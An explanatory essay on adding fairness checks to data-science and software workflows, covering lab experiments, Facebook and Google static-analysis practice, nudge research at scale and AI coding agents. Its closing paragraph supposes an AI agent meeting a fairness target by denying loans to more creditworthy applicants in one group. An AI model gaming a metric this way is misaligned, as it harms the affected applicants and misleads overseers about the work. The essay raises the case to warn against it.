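In an invented example, a woman's true score is 250 and three engineers' models predict 210, 230 and 250. Their average is 20 points too low, so the squared bias is 400. The variance is about 267, for a total error of 667. If a reminder led the engineers to predict 220, 230 and 240 instead, the variance would fall to 67 and the total error to 467. The models would be more accurate, but their average prediction would still be 20 points too low.

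Engineers who understood the guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their models were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. This suggests that adding a page of explanation to a prompt may not help a developer like Ben. The result is less relevant to a tool that makes the correction itself or lets the developer apply it with one click.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased code. However, prediction errors were more alike among engineers of the same gender, so averaging models by a man and a woman improved performance. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness (2026)* reports an experiment in which teams ranked software requirements, and fairness came up naturally in their discussions without special training. Who takes part in a discussion may therefore matter even if individual developers'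 code is equally biased.

Cowgill and colleagues don't give the size of these effects in their four-page summary, and they caution that many of the results may be specific to their setting. The engineers also worked in 2019, before AI systems wrote much of developers' code. A developer can now ask an AI agent to apply a correction that these engineers would have had to program. The study is still useful because it varied data and incentives as well as reminders, which none of the embedded-check experiments did.

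### Obeying a warning and reducing a disparity

| Experiment | Change in behaviour | Change in disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues, continuous notes | Far fewer people used race or gender | Smaller F1 gap, little change in recall gap |
| Li and Toxtli-Hernández, warning and chart | About half as many sensitive features | Equal opportunity gap about two thirds smaller |
| Dong and colleagues, story | More responsible behaviours | No significant change |
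| Dong and colleagues, Aequitas | More responsible behaviours | False discovery rates nearly equal |
| Bhat and colleagues, DocML | Three people added ethics information | Not measured |

The experiments' findings are much more consistent on behaviour than on disparities. A participant can follow a warning about race by removing one column, but the disparity may remain if the data still contain proxies for race.

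Removing sensitive features was associated with a much smaller equal opportunity gap in the mortgage experiment but not in the Retrograde study. Proxies for those features could explain the difference. In the Retrograde data, Harrison and colleagues deliberately made income, ZIP code and loan type depend on applicants' demographics, and about half the people with continuous notes kept ZIP code. One participant removed the loan term as a proxy but kept the loan amount, another proxy, because deciding on a loan without it seemed impossible. The mortgage data may have contained weaker proxies, or the chart may have helped people find fairer models.

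The choice of measure also makes these results hard to compare. In the extended bank example, approving more creditworthy applicants in group B would narrow the equal opportunity gap, but the group's false discovery rate would stay high if the bank also approved everyone in it who would default. None of the experiments measured harm to real borrowers, since no one used the models to decide on loans.

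Checking results by group may work partly by making errors surprising. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases (2025)* reports a randomised trial inside a real recruitment process, in which coders were almost 20% more likely to catch a mistake when it led to an unexpected result. The trial wasn't about fairness, but an unexpectedly low approval rate for group B might prompt the bank's data scientists to look for a mistake. But someone who already expected that group to do badly might see the figure as confirmation that the model works.

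### Early and late checks

The Retrograde experiment is the only one of these that directly compared showing the same notes at different times. Eleven of 17 people used race or gender when the notes came at the end, compared with five of 17 when they came throughout. This is suggestive evidence for early notes (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08). The experiment can't show that early notes made the finished models perform more equally across groups, because both groups of participants saw the report on group performance at about the same stage and their models had similar gaps.

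The results with Aequitas are a reason to keep trying late checks. All six data scientists who used it went back and revised earlier steps, even though the toolkit examined their models after training. They may have been more willing to do so because each model had taken less than an hour of work. Aequitas was also the main difference between their first and second sessions, whereas people in the Retrograde study received a whole set of notes near the end of a two-hour task.

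The timing of the notes also affected when people worked hardest. Many participants with continuous notes put most of their effort into the first fifth of the task, while those with notes at the end did most of their repeated revisions in the last fifth.

### Less confidence in the model

Checks can make people less satisfied with their work even when the checks improve it. In the Retrograde study, 47% of participants without notes said they would be uncomfortable deploying their model, compared with 65% of those with continuous notes and 76% of those with notes at the end. Participants with notes most often gave fairness as the reason, while those without mainly wanted higher accuracy or more time to try other techniques. In the mortgage experiment, participants with the warning and chart also rated their models as less morally acceptable, though chance could explain the difference.

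Li and Toxtli-Hernández argue that this uncertainty may be desirable, and they have a point. If a model has a 20-point gap, a developer who knows about it should be less comfortable than one who doesn't. But uncertainty is only useful if the developer can act on it. In the Retrograde study, 14 of the 17 people with continuous notes felt limited or stuck in some way, compared with eight of the 17 without notes, and many wanted more concrete solutions.

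Managers may react to doubts about a model's fairness by abandoning it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to drop AI in favour of human review, and they expected more lawsuits and bad publicity. This happened even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and when engineers could improve it. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect.

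This suggests that a fairness check should show how the current process performs, if the company has the data. If the bank's loan officers approve good applicants from the two groups at rates 30 points apart, replacing them with a model that has a 20-point gap would be an improvement. A manager who sees only the model's gap might keep the loan officers and leave more people from group B without loans. The company should still try to narrow the model's gap, since 20 points is serious.

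### Missing deadlines, managers and repetition

Participants in these experiments had already agreed to spend the time. Harrison and colleagues paid $80 for a session, and Dong and colleagues paid $25 an hour. In terms of the earlier formula, these payments covered the effort of checking and at least the start of any repair. The mortgage experiment was a somewhat tougher test of its warning, because participants had a strict time limit and instructions to maximise performance. But unticking a box took them only a moment, and nobody had to postpone a product or tell a customer about a delay.

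No participant had to persuade a manager to pay for a repair either. Dong and colleagues therefore describe results from controlled studies like theirs as an upper bound on how well such measures work.

Being in a study can also change behaviour. Even when the instructions don't mention fairness, participants who see repeated notes about race and gender can easily guess what the researchers care about. In three of the four embedded-check studies, the researchers tested tools they had built themselves. Their results may still be right, but independent teams should repeat the studies, preferably after publishing which outcomes they will count.

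Larger experiments would be expensive. If a check reduced the share of people who use race or gender from 70% to 50%, researchers would need about 90 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the rate Harrison and colleagues found participants on Prolific, recruiting those 180 people would mean screening more than 20,000.

The experiments also can't show whether people make a habit of a check or just click through it once it is familiar, because participants were new to each tool and used it for at most two hours.

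## Evidence from live workflows

To test whether a built-in fairness check helps, a company could record what share of its models had a comparison by group before and after it added the check, how many of the gaps someone then narrowed, and whether people still used the check a year later. It could also track similar teams without the check to estimate how much would have changed anyway.

Little of the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed comes from live workflows. They note that researchers often evaluate academic tools apart from the constraints of real development, and they urge the field to move from cataloguing problems to testing remedies in the workplace. The review does cite signs that some aids are useful. In a 2023 study by Yildirim and colleagues, for example, practitioners said a Google design guidebook had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. But these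 impressions don't show how many products changed.

Most of the evidence from real workplaces is indirect. Some practitioners have described how they embedded fairness checks themselves, software companies have measured what programmers do with automated bug reports, and governments have tested nudges on millions of people.

### Adding fairness questions to a privacy review

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. All had already worked on fairness with colleagues in other roles.

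One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company repeatedly refused to adopt it. Every team did have to complete a ten-question privacy impact assessment before launching an AI product or feature, and a colleague suggested adding some fairness questions to it. This worked, and the data scientist no longer had to persuade anyone to fill in a separate checklist.

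The researchers call this tactic piggybacking. It reduces friction, because teams don't have to find or remember another form. It also uses an existing incentive, because a team that skips the form can't launch. A notebook prompt that users can dismiss lacks that incentive. But the incentive is only to answer the questions, so teams may do little more than tick boxes unless someone reads the answers and can send them back.

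The data scientist said that more people from other teams then got in touch, wanting to work on fairness. This benefit is plausible, but the person reporting it had also promoted the change. The researchers didn't measure how carefully teams answered the questions or whether any team changed a product as a result.

A product manager in the same study also added small fairness steps to existing privacy work. Both the product manager and the data scientist wanted a separate fairness process eventually, and the data scientist doubted that relying on the privacy team was sustainable. Privacy and fairness can also conflict. A privacy reviewer might reasonably advise the bank to delete its records of applicants' race, and then nobody could calculate the equal opportunity gap.

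All the participants who used this tactic worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees. A startup with no formal privacy review could not use it, because the questions are added to an existing review.

The product manager also fitted fairness into existing habits in another way. Engineers at the company were used to numerical targets, so the manager scored their work from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any feature without an analysis of fairness or explainability. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. This incentive takes little effort, but it seems to reward having an analysis more than having a fair model. Other participants who used numbers to persuade engineers worried about what the numbers left out.

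Someone also has to build fairness work into everyday routines. One engineer at a small consultancy used their spare time to write an introduction to fairness for colleagues, and it later became standard material for new employees. Updating it took a lot of work, which managers usually overlooked. Most participants' employers didn't count fairness work in annual evaluations, although a few companies now include documentation in performance targets.

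### Rewriting a checklist

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners would adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. The checklist, which some of the same researchers helped design, covers six phases, from imagining a system to monitoring it after release. One item is to test a prototype with varied users and break down the results by group, and another is to set up a way to respond to complaints.

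The researchers interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. Participants edited the checklist while thinking aloud and drew storyboards of how their teams would use it. Only three had used this checklist before, and one had used a different ethics checklist. The others mostly described what they would do. The researchers didn't watch any team use the checklist on a project, and they recommend that others do so. Deng and colleagues therefore overstate the study's findings when they cite it in their review as evidence that practitioners now build such checklists into their workflows.

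The interviews still show how much work a ready-made checklist leaves to its users. Participants wanted to add rules from their own fields, such as American privacy law for health records. Some wanted to skip irrelevant stages or regroup the items by theme. Several wanted to put the checklist into the software their teams used to plan and release products, but many companies' in-house tools don't easily accept such additions.

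Even a well-placed item can be hard to act on. One participant liked a question about who would gain or lose power because of a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" Someone would have to turn the question into tasks, assign them and set deadlines. Project management software also tends to mark a task as finished once someone ticks it off, but a team may need to compare groups again whenever the model or its users change.

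Customising a checklist can also introduce mistakes. Madaio and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a team adapted a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The adapted template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset. The bank could make the same mistake if it removed questions about language from its loan checklist and then reused the checklist for a chatbot.

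One participant wanted to add fairness to existing reviews because of "review fatigue", the weariness staff feel after facing one approval process after another. Fewer forms would help, but participants also didn't know who would judge the answers. They generally expected product or project managers to adapt the checklist. Several wanted a qualified person to approve the completed work, but most said their teams had nobody with enough expertise. It was also unclear who could stop a launch after a bad result.

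A participant who had used an ethics checklist in health projects said that discussing it at the start made later conversations easier. When a colleague asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to its earlier decision that it needed those variables to measure disparities. Automating the whole checklist would remove the need for that discussion, but the team might lose the shared understanding that came from it.

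### Bug reports at Facebook

Software companies have much better data on what happens when a warning is moved into people's normal work. Many use static analysis tools, which look for errors in code without running it.

Facebook's static analysis tool, Infer, finds errors such as ones that crash a phone app. At first, Facebook ran it once a night on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team thought fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

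The team then started running Infer on each change developers submitted for code review, in which colleagues read new code before it joins the main codebase. Infer's comments appeared alongside the human reviewers' comments, typically within about 20 minutes. Developers then fixed more than 70% of the reported problems, although the analysis and its false alarm rate had not changed.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The nightly reports interrupted their current task to make them diagnose a problem in other code, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the code in question. The nightly reports also often went to people who hadn't written the code or no longer worked on it, but a comment on a new change was nearly always relevant to the person who received it.

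This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the two sets of bugs probably differed. The nightly run covered old code that people were already using, so some of its errors may have mattered little in practice. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey with a similar contrast, in which Google's developers considered 74% of the problems flagged while they were building a program to be real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. By that stage, tests and reviewers had probably caught most of the serious errors. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from reporting more important bugs, but it's hard to believe this explains a rise from almost nothing to 70%.

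### Google's limit on false alarms

Google's experience shows that putting warnings in the workflow isn't enough. Sadowski and colleagues, who worked on the company's tools, describe three failed attempts to introduce a bug finder called FindBugs.

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| A dashboard of results from a nightly run, from 2006 | Developers seldom used it, because it was outside their usual work and mixed old problems with new ones |
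| Bug reports and a companywide week of fixing, 2009 | Engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640 of them (16%) |
| Automatic comments during code review | False alarms cost the tool developers' trust, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different results. Google dropped it in 2011 |

The third attempt put the warnings in roughly the place that worked so well at Facebook. Google later succeeded there with a system called Tricorder, which had strict rules for warnings. Each had to be easy to understand, include guidance on fixing the problem, and have the potential to improve the code significantly. Fewer than 10% could be "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which developers took no positive action. Under this definition, a correct warning counts if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing, while a mistaken one doesn't count if it leads the developer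 to improve the code.

Google allows no effective false positives in warnings that stop a program from being built. Before turning on such a check, the team responsible finds and fixes every existing example of the problem, so developers aren't blocked by someone else's old mistake. Google also found that developers ignored ordinary warnings during the build, so it made the checks compulsory.

Sadowski and colleagues say they first chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but found that it suited developers. Reviewers can click "Please fix" to ask the code's author to act on a warning, and anyone involved in the review can click "Not useful". If too many people click "Not useful", the team switches the check off until the check's author improves it. In early 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times, about 5% of the total. This probably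 understates dissatisfaction, because someone who ignores a warning may click neither button.

A small change of wording can make a check more useful. One check correctly warned developers that they were passing too many arguments to a function, but about once a week someone reported the warning as wrong because they hadn't realised that the function recognised only one type of placeholder. Once the warning included this information, the complaints stopped.

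Without such limits, people can get so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) explains that one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that unimportant warnings can hide a serious one. A fairness check would compete with all of these for attention.

### Is a disparity like a bug?

In a typical error that Infer reports, one line of code retrieves a value that may be missing, and a later line uses it without a check. Everyone agrees this is a mistake, and the programmer who made the change can usually fix it by adding the check.

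The bank's 20-point gap is much harder to deal with, because colleagues may disagree about how to fix it. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the gap, since one department collected the data, another chose the threshold, and the data scientist only retrained the model. A code review comment would reach the data scientist at a convenient moment, but couldn't give them authority over the other two departments.

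Some fairness problems are more like bugs. If a data scientist writes a line that deletes every applicant with a missing income, the software can flag that line to the person who wrote it while it is still easy to fix. Facebook's results are therefore more encouraging for checks on data preparation than for assessments of finished models.

The bank could also copy Infer's practice of reporting only new problems by warning a data scientist when a change widens the gap. This would connect the problem to a particular piece of work. However, a model that already had a 20-point gap could keep it forever without triggering a warning. Google fixed all the old bugs before it turned a check on, but that first repair is the difficult part for the bank.

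Google's limit would also be hard for a fairness check to meet. Suppose the bank tests 300 new versions of its models in a year, each on a fresh sample with 800 creditworthy applicants from group A and 200 from group B. Six versions have a real 20-point gap, and the rest approve 90% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. A warning triggered by a gap of five points or more would catch all six, but it would also go off by chance for about one in 30 of the other 294. The bank would get around ten false warnings and six correct ones, so more than 60% would be wrong.

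Raising the threshold to a little over seven points would cut the expected number of false alarms to less than one a year. The check would still catch the six large gaps, but it would miss most real gaps of five or six points. If the bank has the data for larger test samples, it could use a lower threshold.

Users not acting on warnings is a bigger problem than chance. Of the people who saw Retrograde's notes throughout the experiment, 29% still used race or gender, 47% used ZIP code and 65% deleted every incomplete row. Some may have had good reasons or taken other steps. But if Google counted these cases as warnings that got no positive response, it would switch off all three checks.

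That rule makes sense for advice on tidying code, but in lending it could remove the warnings that developers find most inconvenient. Developers may ignore a fairness warning because it was useless, because the repair was too hard, or because nobody rewarded them for making it. The bank could ask developers to choose among these reasons when they dismiss a warning, and have someone outside the team check a sample of the answers. It should fix or remove useless warnings, but send the others to someone who can provide data, time or a decision.

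Google's tools benefited from code review as well as good timing. Sadowski and colleagues say that management typically didn't require engineers to use static analysis. But a colleague had to approve every change, and reviewers typically withheld approval until the author had dealt with their comments, including any automated ones they had endorsed. Developers therefore had an immediate reason to respond, which the bank's data scientists would lack if nobody reviewed their fairness results.

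### Nudges outside academic studies

The experiments with embedded fairness checks found some large effects in small groups. Research on nudges in other fields suggests that such effects often shrink when organisations use the same idea on a large scale.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which design and test nudges for government agencies. The nudge units' 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the academic papers and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

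The smaller figure is still an 8% increase over what people did without the nudge, and a cheap message that reaches a million people could change the behaviour of 14,000. But the figure is only about a sixth of the academic average.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Suppose 17.5% of people normally respond to a letter, and a new version truly raises this to 18.9%. In a trial with 200 people in each group, only a difference of about 7.4 points or more would be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published success from a trial of this size would exaggerate the true effect at least fivefold, even if the researchers had done nothing wrong. The nudge units' figures avoid this problem because they include the trials that failed. Most of the remaining difference came from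 the kinds of nudge and the subjects they dealt with.

Experts also tend to be too optimistic. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos report that most people they asked to predict the nudge units' results guessed too high, though those who worked on nudges professionally were almost exactly right.

Researchers also dispute the average effect of nudges in academic studies. Mertens and colleagues combined many of these studies in 2022 and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Their corrected average was 0.04, and another team's was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

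These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies never appeared. Mertens and colleagues' own adjusted estimates were 0.31 assuming moderate publication bias and 0.03 assuming severe bias. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an average across such different studies is meaningless. Knowing the average effect of moving fruit in a cafeteria and rewording a tax letter wouldn't help the bank predict the effect of a fairness prompt.

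Some nudges might work even if the average effect is near zero, because Maier and colleagues found that effects varied in almost every area they examined, as PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) reports. The nudge units' trials are better evidence on this point because they don't require a correction for missing studies, and they show a small but real average effect. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes inconsistent results and smaller effects at scale than researchers had expected. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion to Maier and colleagues about climate measures that offer people no incentive.

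The nudge units' experience gives a rough idea of how cautious to be about fairness checks. Retrograde's continuous notes were associated with a 42-point drop in the share of people using race or gender. If that drop shrank in the same proportion as the nudge effects, about seven points would remain. Reliably detecting a fall from 71% to 64% would take around 740 data scientists in each of two groups.

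A notebook tool may work better than government nudges, which often reach people who give them only a few seconds' attention, because it can show data scientists specific facts about their own data. A comparison that runs by default may also work better than a message suggesting one, since developers would have to do something to avoid it. But a bank deciding whether to buy such a tool should plan for a modest improvement and measure the actual effect.

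### Which changes last

Even a successful trial may not lead to lasting change. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 nudge trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities had adopted the tested nudge after only 27% of them. The strength of the evidence barely predicted which nudges the cities kept. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a communication the city already used or created a new one.

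The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2023) reports that cities adopted 67% of changes to existing processes, compared with 27% overall, so they must have kept far fewer of the entirely new ones. The researchers mainly attribute this to organisational inertia. Once a city has changed an annual letter, it will probably send the new version the next year unless someone objects.

The data scientist who added questions to the privacy form may therefore have chosen a good way to make them last. The form will go out again with the next product even if the data scientist leaves, whereas a separate fairness checklist would need someone else to promote it. But useless questions can last just as easily, so the bank should decide at the start when to review the questions and what evidence would lead it to change or drop them.

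### When AI agents write the code

AI agents now write much of the code that developers once wrote themselves. The evidence from Facebook and Google dates from when people wrote and corrected nearly all code, so some of its lessons will probably apply better than others today.

Agents should reduce the work of both checking and repair. In the earlier example, an embedded check and any repair took an expected 12.25 hours, nearly all from the possible 40-hour repair. Suppose 25 of those 40 hours were programming and retraining, which an agent could do with one hour of human supervision. The repair would then take 16 hours of people's time, and the expected total would fall to about five hours. Most of the remaining work is finding data and getting other departments to agree, which an agent can't do for people.

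Timing may also matter less for agents. Facebook's developers resented the nightly reports partly because switching tasks took a lot of mental effort. An agent can start on an old problem without interrupting a developer, so a nightly list of fairness problems might become practical again. But a person still has to approve the results, and reviewers who receive far more code than before could easily develop alert fatigue.

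A team can give its agents standing instructions for a project, such as "compare approval rates among creditworthy applicants by group whenever you retrain the model". This could work better than reminding a busy employee, since the agent would have no deadline to meet. The bank could test this by giving agents the same modelling tasks with either no mention of fairness, a general request to be fair, or the specific instruction. It would need to check whether the agents ran the comparison, ran it correctly, and clearly reported bad results to someone who could act on them.

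The bank would need to word the instruction carefully. If it told an agent to keep working until the equal opportunity gap was below five points, the agent could succeed by making the model approve 592 of group A's 800 creditworthy applicants instead of 720. Group A's approval rate would fall from 90% to 74%, four points above group B's 70%. The model would pass the test, but it would reject 128 more creditworthy applicants from group A and approve no more from group B.
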